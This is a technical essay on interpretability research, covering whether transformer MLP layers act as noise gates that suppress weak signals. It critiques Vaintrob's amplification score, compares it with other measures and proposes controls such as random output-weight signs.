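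SoLU was meant to discourage superposition. It leaves a feature that strongly activates one neuron almost unchanged, but shrinks a feature that is spread thinly over many neurons. To test whether this made neurons easier to understand, evaluators looked at text that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing whether the neuron came from an ordinary model or a SoLU model. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons. In a 64-layer model, the figures were 33% and 42%.

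Models that used SoLU alone to suppress small activations performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a layer normalisation after SoLU, which subtracts the mean of the layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. They later suspected that this step lets features survive in small activations.

If the four neurons have pre-activations of 1, 0, 1 and 0, SoLU returns about 0.37, 0, 0.37 and 0, which normalisation turns into 1, −1, 1 and −1. Pre-activations of 4, 1, 4 and 1 give the same normalised values, even though their larger SoLU outputs are about five times as large. A weak pattern can therefore reach the next step at full strength if no neuron in the layer is strongly active. A 1 beside two 4s stays suppressed, because normalisation rescales all the outputs together.

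Elhage and colleagues describe two tiers of features. Upper-tier features each have their own neuron and dominate whenever they are active, while lower-tier features are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when the upper tier is inactive. To look for the lower tier, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After normalisation, weak activations were unrelated to those words much more often than strong ones were. He sorted the examples informally and without blinding.

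The recovered performance is the more interesting evidence because it suggests that a model's performance depends on what its small activations contain. This evidence is still indirect, since the researchers first added the normalisation to make training easier, and it may have improved performance partly for that reason. They have also become more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability, because a neuron with one clear meaning when strongly active can have many others when weakly active.

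### Small in size, small in effect, or uninformative

An activation can be small in three senses, and it is often small in one but not another. One sense is size, the number the neuron outputs, which depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a gated neuron, dividing the weights that produce u (the factor that doesn't pass through the nonlinearity) by ten and multiplying the output weights by ten makes the neuron's outputs ten times smaller but leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a small activation can matter a lot if its weights are large. Pruning by size works because training does not usually produce such extreme differences in scale.

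How much an activation matters depends on which behavior one measures after removing it. Pruning barely lowers Gemma-3-12B's accuracy, but it makes perplexity so bad that the model would be judged useless by that measure. Scores on many of the benchmarks depend only on which of a few answers the model rates most likely, so they could miss damage that affects all the answers alike.

Finally, an activation is uninformative if its value contains no information about the input that the model could use. A neuron that outputs 5 for every token has a large effect but carries no information. Small values can be informative together even when each is nearly useless alone. Suppose 400 neurons each carry the same signal of 0.1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise in each neuron is five times the signal, but averaging all 400 reduces it to 0.025, a quarter of the signal.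 Deleting any one of these neurons would barely change the average, but a threshold that silenced all of them would remove the signal.

The noise-gate proposal depends on small values being uninformative, but pruning experiments measure only how much those values affect the model's output. If a model stores the same information in two places, deleting either copy has little effect, so informative values can look like noise.

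## How can a layer's preference for large signals be measured?

Pruning experiments show how much a model depends on its small activations, but they don't compare how a layer treats weak and strong signals along the same direction. Dmitry Vaintrob proposed the amplification score in 2026 to make this comparison. Four other measures address parts of the same question, and all five can indicate a noise gate where there is none or miss a real one.

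### The amplification score

Let x be the residual stream entering a feed-forward layer and f a unit direction, so that f·x is the signal along f. The layer's local gain along f is fᵀJ(x)f, where J(x) is its Jacobian at x. To compute the score, a researcher runs text through the model, records the signal and the local gain for each token, and splits the tokens at a threshold t:

A(f) = (mean of fᵀJ(x)f where f·x > t) − (mean of fᵀJ(x)f where f·x < t)

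A positive score means that, on average, a small increase in the signal affects the output more when the signal is already strong. *case studies in reverse engineering sparse autoencoder*, a research project from the winter of 2023–24, had already used local gains, in the form of local linear approximations of feed-forward layers, to trace how small GELU models compute particular SAE features.

A linear layer has the same Jacobian for every token, so the two means are equal and the score is zero. The residual connection, which adds x back to the output, contributes fᵀf = 1 to every local gain, so it cancels in the subtraction.

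Layer normalisation breaks this baseline because it divides the stream by its overall size. If the signal along f is s and the rest of the stream has length R, the normalised signal is proportional to s/√(s² + R²). Its slope at s = R is 35% of its slope at s = 0, so even a linear map after the normalisation would give strong signals less local gain than weak ones. Vaintrob avoided this in his main experiments by using a version of GPT-2 small that Apollo Research had trained to work without layer normalisation.

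### One neuron's contribution

For a GELU layer, the score is a sum over neurons:

A(f) = Σ (f·w)(r·f)(S_above − S_below)

Here r and w are a neuron's input and output weights, and S_above and S_below are its mean GELU slopes over the tokens above and below the threshold. The weights determine the first two factors, so the text affects only the slopes.

The neuron from the earlier example has an input weight of 6 along f and a bias of −3. Suppose it also writes back along f with a weight of 0.1. GELU's slope is −0.08 for interference of 0.16 and 1.01 for a signal of 1. Multiplying each slope by 6 × 0.1 gives local gains of −0.05 and 0.61, and the score is the difference between them, 0.66. The residual connection adds 1 to each gain, making them 0.95 and 1.61, so the score stays the same.

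Another way to define gain is to hold GELU's gate Φ(z) fixed and use its value in place of the slope, as *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) does. For a neuron without a bias, this gain is the ratio of output to input. The table compares the two definitions.

| Neuron | Gain based on | Gain at 0.16 | Gain at 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of −3 | slope | −0.05 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
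| Bias of −3 | gate value | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| No bias | slope | 0.64 | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| No bias | gate value | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The definitions give nearly the same result when the bias puts the threshold between noise and signal. Without the bias, their results differ even in sign, and the neuron would count as a very weak limiter under the amplification score, which uses the slope.

The sum also shows which neurons raise the score. If a neuron's slope rises with its pre-activation, it contributes positively whenever it writes along f, whether it reads f or −f. A neuron that reads −f has a negative r·f, but strong signals along f lower its slope, so the difference between its slopes is also negative and the two minus signs cancel. Depletion neurons can therefore raise or lower the score. Oh and colleagues found that most neurons in GELU models write against what they read, but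 this doesn't determine the sign of the score along any particular direction.

### Searching for the highest scores

A fixed threshold can select very different shares of tokens along different directions. If signals are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, a threshold of 2 puts 42% of tokens in the upper group for the first and 2.3% for the second. *J-Lens*, a LessWrong post about a failed replication on GPT-2, shows how raw sizes can mislead. It tested a tool that translates activations into tokens. Keeping only the largest values made the tool seem to win at 7 of 11 layers, but its top choices across all prompts were just nine different tokens, all generic filler. The post traced these tokens to a few dimensions in which GPT-2 has extremely large activations.

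Vaintrob therefore whitens the activations. If C is their covariance matrix and x is measured from its mean, the whitened score uses

signal = fᵀC⁻¹x  and  local gain = fᵀC⁻¹J(x)f

with f scaled so that fᵀC⁻¹f = 1. This is the ordinary score, computed in coordinates where every direction has a variance of 1. The residual connection still adds exactly 1 to each gain. Vaintrob considers whitening a technical detail that most of his results do not need.

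A drawback of whitening is that it also magnifies directions along which activations hardly vary. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* gives typical condition numbers of 10 million to 100 million for transformer activations, where the condition number is the ratio of the largest spread along any direction to the smallest. With a ratio this large, small errors in estimating C can greatly distort the whitened score along the directions with the least spread.

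Vaintrob uses gradient ascent to find the directions with the highest scores. Doubling f would quadruple fᵀJ(x)f, so the search keeps f at length 1. It starts from a text activation, takes a small step in the direction that raises the score fastest, rescales f to length 1, and repeats until the score stops rising.

The score for a given split of the tokens is fᵀDf, where D is the mean Jacobian above the threshold minus the mean Jacobian below it. A tiny step usually moves no token across the threshold, so it pulls f towards the top eigenvector of (D + Dᵀ)/2, which maximises fᵀDf. As f turns, tokens cross the threshold, which changes the split and therefore D. If the split never changed, the search would almost always end at the same direction or its exact opposite, so any other end points must come from changes in the split.

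Vaintrob likens this search to Andrew Mack's work on MELBO. *Deep causal transcoding* describes the MELBO family of methods as learning perturbations of a model's internals, with uses such as detecting backdoors. The amplification search measures only gains within one layer, so it can return directions that have little effect on the model's behavior.

Searching for low scores instead of high ones finds attenuated directions, where the layer's local gain falls as the signal grows. The score of −f at threshold −t is minus the score of f at threshold t, so with a threshold of zero, the two searches find the same directions with opposite signs.

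A single direction can also be amplified at one threshold and attenuated at another. Hänni and colleagues' rounding step rises only between 1/3 and 2/3, with a slope of 3. If signals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its score is +1.5 at a threshold of 1/3 and −1.5 at a threshold of 2/3. Vaintrob found that most of the simple directions in his search behaved like this, and suggests that the layer both boosts signals and stops them from growing too large.

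### Where the score goes wrong

The rounding step scores exactly zero at a threshold of 1/2. It also scores zero at any threshold if all readings are near 0.16 or 1, even though it removes the noise completely by turning 0.16 into 0 and leaving 1 at 1. This happens because the score measures a change in slope, and a perfect digital gate is flat around the values it cleans up.

A neuron can have a high score from pure noise. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives how GELU changes the variance of gradients when its inputs are normally distributed. For standard normal pre-activations, the slope averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.45, so local gain varies widely from token to token even without a signal. If f is the neuron's only input and the threshold is zero, the mean slope is 0.91 above the threshold and 0.09 below it, so the neuron contributes the difference, 0.82, times the product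 of its weights.

In a layer with random weights, about half the neurons would write along f and half against it, so their contributions would mostly cancel. A high score for a direction chosen in advance is therefore evidence that the neurons' weights are coordinated.

Another weakness is that the score does not show what opened the gate. Suppose a neuron reads f with a weight of 1 and a perpendicular direction g with a weight of 6, has a bias of −3, and writes along f with a weight of 0.1. On tokens with strong signals along f, the components along f and g are both 1. On the other tokens, they are 0.16 and 0. The pre-activations are then 4 and −2.84, and the score is 0.10. But if g stays at 0, raising the signal along f from 0.16 to 1 lifts the pre-activation only to −2, and the gate stays shut. The local gain along f is higher on tokens with strong signals because those tokens also have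 a large component along g, not because of the signals themselves.

### Gain curves

Plotting the layer's whole response avoids having to choose a threshold. If F(x) is the layer's output, including the residual stream, the gain curve for one token is

G(s) = f·F(x + (s − f·x)f)

To measure this preference, we can replace a token's real signal along a direction f with a range of values s, leave everything perpendicular to f unchanged, and plot the layer's output along f against s. If the layer acted as a noise gate, suppressing small signals and passing large ones, the curve would be nearly flat for small s and steeper for large s. This method requires only a direction, some real activations and repeated runs of the layer, not a Jacobian.

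In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured similar curves for a feed-forward layer of Pythia-410M. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the layer's inputs and another on its outputs, and penalised large entries in the Jacobian between them so that each output feature would depend on few input features. They then varied one active input feature at a time and recorded how an active output feature changed. The vast majority of the curves were straight lines. Many of the others were shaped like a JumpReLU, a function that outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it.

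The local slopes also predicted the effects of larger changes well. When Farnik and colleagues lowered an input feature by 1 (the median value was 2.5), the Jacobian almost exactly predicted how much the output changed for 97.7% of pairs. This supports using Jacobians in the amplification score, at least for changes of that size.

The curves provide less clear evidence about noise gates. Farnik and colleagues examined only features that were already active, whereas a gate should matter most for weak traces of absent features. Their training method also produced straighter curves than ordinary sparse autoencoders did. Even the JumpReLU shapes may not come from the language model, because the output autoencoder keeps only its 32 largest features for each token. Setting a feature to zero when it drops out of the top 32 would produce a threshold in the curve even if the layer had none.

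A useful control was to repeat the Jacobian measurement on a model with random weights. The trained model's Jacobian had far fewer large entries, even with ordinary autoencoders. The difference shows that training affects which features influence each other, but not that it produces gates.

A gain curve can mislead when it is measured at values of x that real text never produces. For example, if f and g always occur together, varying f alone produces such values. Plotting real outputs against real signals avoids this problem but does not separate correlation from cause. Suppose a neuron reads only g, with a weight of 6 and a bias of −3, and writes along f with a weight of 0.1. If g is 1 when f is 1 and 0 when f is 0.16, the layer turns the strong signal into 1.30 and leaves the weak one at 0.16. In the plot, the layer would appear to amplify strong signals along f by 30%, although its nonlinear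 part does not read f.

### Signal-to-noise ratio

The most direct test of a noise gate is whether it raises the signal-to-noise ratio. For readings along f, one version of the ratio is

SNR = (mean with the feature present − mean with it absent) / standard deviation with it absent

The measure is the SNR after the layer divided by the SNR before it. Any linear rescaling of the reading gives exactly 1.

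Measuring a layer's preference for large signals requires knowing when a feature is present, and nobody has such labels for most of a language model's features. Sparse autoencoders can estimate them, but the measurement then counts the autoencoders' errors as signal or noise. Signal and noise are also hard to separate in a model's weights. A Transformer Circuits Thread study of a one-layer model could not determine from a single prediction which weights were useful and which were noise that the model tolerated.

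Even with perfect labels, a higher SNR doesn't always make a feature easier to detect. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.16 and the signal adds 1. Cubing every reading raises the SNR from 6.3 to about 68. But cubing keeps the readings in the same order, so a detector with a threshold of 0.125 on the cubed readings makes the same mistakes as one with a threshold of 0.5 on the originals. The same holds for any function that always increases. Gating a single reading cannot add information about the feature, but gating helps when a later step combines many readings, because the small errors then add up to less.

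### The residual of the best linear fit

A noise gate is nonlinear, so another approach is to measure how badly a linear map imitates the layer. If y is the layer's output, Wx + b the best linear fit and ȳ the mean output, the share of variance that the fit leaves unexplained is

U = mean of |y − (Wx + b)|² / mean of |y − ȳ|²

Applying the same formula to f·y gives a value for one direction. The fit needs only inputs and outputs, but it needs many of them. Pythia-2.8B has 2,560 dimensions, so the 10,000 tokens in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* provide fewer than four tokens per coefficient in a row of W.

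In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) showed that the linear fit can be computed without sampling individual inputs if the inputs are normally distributed with a known mean and covariance. They used Stein's lemma, which states that if z and x are jointly normal, the covariance of σ(z) with x equals the covariance of z with x multiplied by the mean slope of σ. The best linear map therefore replaces each neuron with a straight line at its mean slope, and its matrix W is the layer's average Jacobian. The linear fit averages over all tokens together, whereas the amplification score compares the averages of two groups.

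Assuming normal inputs is a serious limitation here because sparse features produce many readings near zero and a few large ones, and a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance has no such clusters. Belrose and Rigg also extended the method to mixtures of normal distributions, which can represent clusters if a researcher knows where they are.

The main failure of U is that it has no sign. Let x be a standard normal signal and compare two layers:

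x + ReLU(x), with a slope of 1 below zero and 2 above it

2x − ReLU(x), with a slope of 2 below zero and 1 above it

The first favors large positive signals and the second does the opposite, so their amplification scores at a threshold of zero are +1 and −1. But the best linear fit to each is 1.5x plus a constant, which leaves 3.9% of the variance unexplained.

A small residual doesn't rule out a threshold, whether the fitted function is linear or curved. Belrose and Rigg trained a small ReLU network to recognise handwritten digits and found that quadratic functions explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs, even at the end of training. A fit this good is compatible with sharp gates. With standard normal inputs, a quadratic explains 97% of the variance in the output of a single ReLU, which has a sharp threshold at zero.

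### Kurtosis

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a reading s = f·x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

K = mean of (s − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A gate shrinks small values and keeps large ones, which often makes the tails heavier, so a rise in kurtosis from a layer's input to its output could be a sign of gating. Kurtosis is the easiest of the measures to compute, since it requires only activations and a direction.

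If a feature is present on 1% of tokens with a strength of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.16, the kurtosis of the readings is about 10. Removing all the noise raises it to 98. For a feature present on half of all tokens, removing the same noise lowers the kurtosis from 1.35 to 1. Kurtosis is misleading for any feature present on between 21% and 79% of tokens, because it falls as noise is removed.

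Kurtosis also rises when the input contains no signal. A ReLU raises the kurtosis of normal noise from 3 to about 5.4 because it sets half the values to zero. A researcher would have to subtract that increase before treating a rise as evidence that the layer separates signal from noise.

Kurtosis is also very sensitive to outliers because it raises deviations from the mean to the fourth power. Adding a single value of 50 to 10,000 standard normal values increases kurtosis from 3 to about 400. In GPT-2, a few tokens with extreme activations could therefore determine the result.

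The table compares the five measures.

| Measure | What it compares | What it needs | Failure case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification score | Mean local gain above and below a threshold | Direction, threshold, activations, Jacobians | Perfect rounding of readings near 0.16 and 1 scores 0 |
| Gain curve | Output along f at each signal strength | Direction, realistic starting activations, repeated runs of the layer | Varying f alone can create inputs that never occur |
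| Change in signal-to-noise ratio | Separation of signal and noise before and after the layer | Direction, labels for when the feature is present | Cubing raises the ratio from 6.3 to 68 without improving detection |
| Residual of best linear fit | Real output and the best linear prediction | Many inputs and outputs, or the weights and a normal distribution of inputs | Expander and limiter both leave 3.9% unexplained |
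| Change in kurtosis | Heaviness of tails before and after the layer | Direction, activations | ReLU raises pure noise from 3 to 5.4 |

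## Does the amplification score show computation or the shape of the activations?

Vaintrob's results with the amplification score come from a preliminary project that he did in about a week with an AI coding assistant. He published the code and asked readers for criticism and help finding bugs. There seems to be no independent replication yet.

### What the experiments found

Most experiments use the feed-forward layer in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, in the version without layer normalisation. Vaintrob scored several kinds of directions on ordinary text and subtracted the typical score of a random direction. Directions taken from the model's activations on test text consistently scored higher than random ones, and SAE features scored higher still. Broad features also scored higher than narrow ones. In a pair of dictionaries with coarse "parent" features and finer "child" features, the parents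 averaged 0.140 and the children 0.104.

Vaintrob searched for the highest-scoring directions by running gradient ascent from more than 100,000 text activations, and every run ended at one of the same four directions. One responds most strongly to the word "the", another to spaces, a third to word fragments and apostrophes, and the fourth to abstract nouns. He then added these directions to the model's activations while it continued a prompt. The word-fragment direction made the model invent odd names and swear, and about half of 24 continuations were negative in tone. The abstract-noun direction made the text somewhat more cheerful. These are informal impressions from small samples.

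SAE features score well, but they are not even approximate local maxima of the score. Vaintrob suspects the four maxima are not features in the usual sense either, except possibly the abstract-noun direction. He thinks their links to certain words may be side effects of some lower-level function of the layer. When he searched for the lowest scores at the same threshold, he found two attenuated directions, which the coding assistant labeled "mid-word fragments" and "function words". He has not explored either direction.

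Other layers and models usually had three to six maxima, which tended to respond to similar kinds of tokens. Llama also had only a few maxima, of similar types, although it tokenizes text differently and uses SwiGLU instead of GELU neurons.

The exact set of maxima depends on the whitening, the text and how the search runs. An earlier, more complicated version of the score, which allowed features to rotate slightly from layer to layer, had around 100 maxima. One of these responded to the first tokens of surnames, mostly men's, and lay close to the later word-fragment direction. Stopping the ascent early also produces more end points. The finding that there are few maxima is therefore more robust than the exact count of four, but it too applies only to the simpler versions of the method.

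The missing layer normalisation may also matter. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* provides versions of GPT-2 without it in all four sizes, made by fine-tuning the originals. Normalisation helps keep neurons' thresholds steady. In Phi-2, Tuomi recalculated the nearly constant component that sets those thresholds, replacing each token's normalisation divisor with the average. The component's variance rose about sevenfold in layer 8 and threefold in layer 24. Unless fine-tuning compensates, gates in a model without normalisation will open and close more with the overall size of the residual stream, which could raise scores along the directions that vary most.

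### The score grows with the spread of the signal

The score is an average over real text, so it depends on the distribution of signals as well as the layer's weights. To see how much the distribution matters, suppose that local gain rises linearly, by c per unit of signal, and that the signal is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. A GELU neuron's gain rises roughly this way when its pre-activation z is small, because GELU's slope near zero is about 0.5 + 0.8z.

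If the threshold is t standard deviations above zero, the mean signal is s·φ(t)/(1 − Φ(t)) above it and −s·φ(t)/Φ(t) below it. The score is c times the difference between the two:

A = c·s·φ(t) / (Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t)))

So if the signal's spread doubles, the score doubles too, with exactly the same weights.

Whitening solves only part of this problem. It places the threshold at the same number of standard deviations along every direction. But local gain is a ratio of output to input, so along a principal component it has the same value whether both are in raw units or in standard deviations. Signals along a component with a wide spread still cover a wider range of the neurons' activation curves, and the factor s remains.

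Whitening can even increase the effect for directions that mix several components. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one component and 1 along another, and a neuron reads the first and writes to the second. A change of one standard deviation in the first is ten raw units, so it moves the second ten times as far as a change of one raw unit would. Whitening therefore multiplies this neuron's contribution by ten for a direction halfway between the two components.

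### The score also depends on the signal's shape

Two signals can have very different scores even if both have a mean of zero and a variance of 1 and exceed the threshold on 2% of tokens. A normally distributed signal with these properties has a score of 2.5c. An on/off signal that equals 7.0 on 2% of tokens and −0.14 on the rest has a score of 7.1c, the highest possible for that variance and share of tokens.

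A straight line exaggerates the difference, because GELU's slope stops rising once the input is large enough. The table shows the scores for a GELU neuron with no bias term, whose input and output weights lie only along the direction in question. The product of those weights is 1, and the threshold again separates the top 2% of tokens.

| Change in pre-activation per standard deviation of signal | Score for a normal signal | Score for an on/off signal |
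|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The signal's shape hardly affects the score when the signal changes the neuron's pre-activation a lot, but when the change is small, an on/off signal scores two and a half times as high as a normally distributed one. Small changes are probably more typical of a real layer, since each neuron receives input from hundreds of directions at once and most of them contribute little to its pre-activation.

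This could explain the order of Vaintrob's results. Random projections of high-dimensional data tend to be close to normally distributed. A direction taken from a real activation points toward a data point, so similar tokens produce a tail of large positive projections. SAE training goes further, selecting directions that are inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few. Even if the layer's gain rose equally steeply along all these directions, the scores would still increase in the order Vaintrob found.

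Repeating the comparison with the threshold at the median would be an easy way to test whether heavy tails explain the SAE features' higher scores. When the threshold separates the top 2%, a long-tailed Laplace distribution scores 3.0c and a normal distribution scores 2.5c. At the median, the Laplace distribution scores lower, at 1.4c compared with 1.6c. If SAE features still scored well above random directions at the median, heavy tails would be a less likely explanation.

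### Why shape alone does not explain a positive average

Spread and shape only multiply c, and c can be negative. For GELU neurons with small pre-activations,

c = 0.8 Σ (w·f)(r·f)²

where r and w are again each neuron's input and output weights. With random output weights, c would be negative as often as positive, so sparse features would have larger scores in both directions but an average close to zero. An average of 0.10 to 0.14 over many SAE features therefore suggests that training has coordinated the output weights with the input weights, assuming that the code is correct.

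The coordination isn't necessarily specific to features. If a layer boosted any large component, whatever its direction, the directions with the longest tails would also have the highest amplification scores.

Vaintrob's random directions provide only limited evidence on this question. He drew some of them from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so they tended to point where activations vary most. On average, they scored almost the same as ordinary random directions. But a direction f and its opposite, −f, are equally likely in such a sample. Their scores cancel exactly at a threshold of zero, for any layer and any text, and can partly cancel at other thresholds. The average could therefore hide large positive and negative scores along high-variance directions, so the spread of the random scores would be more informative.

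This control also leaves the text unchanged. Testing the effect of the activations' shape requires replacing the activations with normally distributed samples that have the same mean and covariance, then scoring the same SAE directions on those samples.

### Are the maxima just principal components?

Vaintrob thinks the results are most likely to be uninteresting if the search is just an elaborate version of PCA. His figures make this a serious possibility. A three-dimensional subspace accounts for 0.976 of the norm of the six directions he found (the four maxima and the two attenuated directions), and the top three principal components account for 0.838 of it.

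Both figures are far above chance. If the six directions were random, the best three-dimensional subspace would hold slightly more than half of their squared length, and three components chosen in advance would hold 0.4%. The score favors spread even after whitening, and a search that favors spread would produce this kind of overlap.

The effect may be stronger because two of the maxima, the "the" direction and the abstract-noun direction, are almost exact opposites. At a threshold of zero, opposite directions have opposite scores, so they could not both be strongly amplified. With a positive threshold they can be, but only if local gain is higher at both ends of their shared axis than in the middle, as in a studio expander. If the gain rises with the square of the signal, the score rises with the square of the spread, so doubling the spread quadruples the score.

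There is also evidence against the PCA explanation. Vaintrob reports that the directions he found agree more closely between layers, and between models, than the principal components do. If the search were only a noisy way of finding principal components, it should not produce better agreement than PCA itself. He also sees no clear reason why PCA would place all six directions so close to a three-dimensional subspace, though this could happen if a few components have such a large spread that they dominate the score everywhere.

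The small number of maxima needs an explanation, because a layer with random weights should have far more. Suppose activations vary equally in all 768 dimensions, and each of 3,072 neurons has input and output weights of length 1 in random directions. Along a typical direction, the sum of (w·f)(r·f)² is around 0.005 in size. But a direction that combines one neuron's input and output directions in the best proportion gets 0.385 from that neuron alone, about 85 times as much. Each neuron would therefore tend to create its own maximum, so there should be thousands where the search could end.

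A high score at a maximum is therefore weak evidence of structure, since a search finds very high scores even in a random layer. Vaintrob's finding that there are few maxima is better evidence. There could be few maxima because training made many neurons work together, or because the activations vary much more along a few directions than along the rest.

### Replacing the text with word pairs

Vaintrob considers the score's dependence on data a problem because he hopes the score reveals something about the weights. To test whether it does, he kept the weights of GPT-2 small but replaced the text with sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it. He got the probabilities of these token pairs, or bigrams, by running the model on single tokens.

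Three of the four maxima and both attenuated directions remained almost unchanged. Another word-fragment direction replaced the abstract-noun direction, and two new directions related to spaces appeared. Vaintrob considers the result promising because even text without wider context was enough to recover most of the original set. He expects short texts written by the model itself to recover all four maxima, but he has not tried it.

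The test shows that most of the maxima don't depend on long-range meaning. It is much weaker evidence against the PCA explanation, because text made of plausible word pairs still contains many spaces, word fragments and instances of "the", and the model still starts from the same embeddings for them. Much of the variation between these kinds of tokens would remain, and so would many of the main principal components. The one maximum that disappeared was also the one that looked most like a concept.

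### Interpretable features in random networks

Three of the four maxima respond to simple kinds of tokens, and an untrained network can also produce directions like that. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features per SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature.

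In the largest model, these descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained network. They were close to useless in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. The random copies did worse in the smallest models. Features of the random copies also usually responded to only one or a few different tokens at every depth, whereas features of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

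Heap and colleagues also passed word vectors and pure Gaussian noise through a small random feed-forward network. For both, SAEs could describe the outputs with fewer active features than they needed for the inputs. So a random nonlinear layer can make activations look sparser, much as a collection of gates would. They stress that SAEs may still find more in trained models than in random ones. Given these results, a readable label such as "spaces" or "word fragments" is not evidence of learned computation, though the abstract-noun direction is harder to dismiss this way.

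Vaintrob takes the high scores of SAE features as a sign that the amplification score tracks something important to the model, but SAE features may also be a poor yardstick. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, whose frequencies varied widely. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variance.

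Researchers trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping each feature direction close to its random starting direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a simple classifier used their features to detect concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used the features to edit facts. These standard tests therefore barely distinguish freely learned directions from nearly random ones.

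The amplification score looks promising in this respect because it separates SAE features from random directions. Scoring the restricted SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues would be a harder test. If the restricted SAEs' directions scored as highly as those of normal SAEs, the score would have the same weakness as the other tests.

### Features of the data and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in the data, from features of the model, which its computations use. A comment on the post gives the example of data that lie on a complicated curve and a layer that only rotates them. Methods that look for sparse directions would still break the curve into separate features, even though the layer rotates every point in the same way. The amplification score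 avoids this mistake because a rotation is linear, so every direction scores zero.

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq imagines a model that represents an elephant as a combination of "gray", "animal" and "large". A sparse autoencoder might find a single elephant feature because the three often occur together in the data, even though the model never handles elephants as a unit.

Suppose the three directions are perpendicular and the layer has a separate gate for each. When a gate opens, it raises the local gain along its own direction by 0.3. The elephant direction is an equal mix of the three. On a token about elephants, all three gates are open, so the local gain along the elephant direction is also 0.3 higher. If most other tokens involve none of the three properties, the elephant direction scores nearly 0.3, as high as the model's real features. We could correctly infer from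 this score that the layer contains gates, but not which directions they belong to.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Tuomi found that the average pre-activation of a neuron in Phi-2 predicted how often the neuron was on, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. This correlation alone is weak evidence that the constant component of the residual stream controls the gates, because it was still 0.87 to 0.93 when Tuomi shuffled the averages among the neurons. Neurons with low averages are rarely above zero, wherever those averages come from. A more informative test replaced the constant component with a random direction of the same length, and the correlation fell to between 0.06 and 0.09.

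*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such tests for the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, by skipping a statistical correction, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper advises researchers to run their full analysis on networks that cannot contain the mechanism they are looking for. It exempts exploratory work, which describes Vaintrob's project well. The controls become necessary when anyone uses his results as evidence that models have learned to gate particular directions.

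Four controls would be especially useful here.

| Control | Result that would favor the shape or spread of activations | Result that would favor learned computation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal samples with the activations' mean and covariance | SAE features lose most of their advantage over random directions | SAE features keep their advantage |
| Random signs for each neuron's output weights | The search still finds a few maxima near the same directions | The maxima scatter and SAE features average zero |
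| Other directions whose signals have the same distribution | They score as highly as SAE features | SAE features score clearly higher |
| Removing the layer's nonlinear response along a direction | Predictions suffer no more than for comparable random directions | Predictions suffer much more |

The normal samples need the right mean as well as the right covariance, because in GPT-2 Medium, according to Tuomi, the mean activation influences neurons' thresholds 15 to 18 times as much as the explicit biases do. If the four maxima still appeared on such samples, sparse features would not be necessary to explain them. The maxima could then come from either the covariance or the learned weights, and only changing the weights could show which.

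Comparing the trained layer with an untrained one changes too much at once. Untrained weights can differ greatly in size from trained ones, so Heap and colleagues also tested random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Random input weights would still lose the learned thresholds. In Tuomi's comparison, the median neuron of Phi-2 had a positive activation on 7.6% of tokens, compared with about half for the median neuron of a random copy.

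Random signs avoid this problem. Flipping the sign of all of a neuron's output weights doesn't change its input, its threshold or its activations on real text. It only destroys the match between the neuron's input and output weights. For a direction chosen in advance, the control doesn't require running the model again. If neuron i contributes aᵢ to the score, random signs would give an average score of zero with a standard deviation of √(Σaᵢ²). A researcher could then express the real score, Σaᵢ, as a number of standard deviations from zero.

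For the maxima, the researcher would have to repeat the whole search after each set of flips. Twenty repetitions would be enough for a first test because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, the probability of a result more extreme than all 20 is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%, under the random alternative.

The control with matched distributions is the most direct test of whether the MLP treats SAE features differently from other directions. For each feature, researchers would look for a direction outside the dictionary with a similar spread and a similar tail of strong signals. They could instead keep the SAE direction and replace each token's signal along it with a normally distributed value of the same rank. This changes only the shape of the signal, but it can create activations that real text never produces.

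The fourth control tests whether the model uses the gating, which the first three don't show. For one direction at a time, a researcher could replace the layer's output along that direction with the best linear prediction and measure how much the model's predictions get worse. They should compare the result with that for random directions where the replacement changes the output by the same amount. Tuomi did something similar in layer 10 of Phi-2. Removing the constant component shifted the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, about 24 times as much as an equally large change along a random direction. Replacing the component's direction with the corresponding, nearly parallel direction from layer 18 caused almost no shift.

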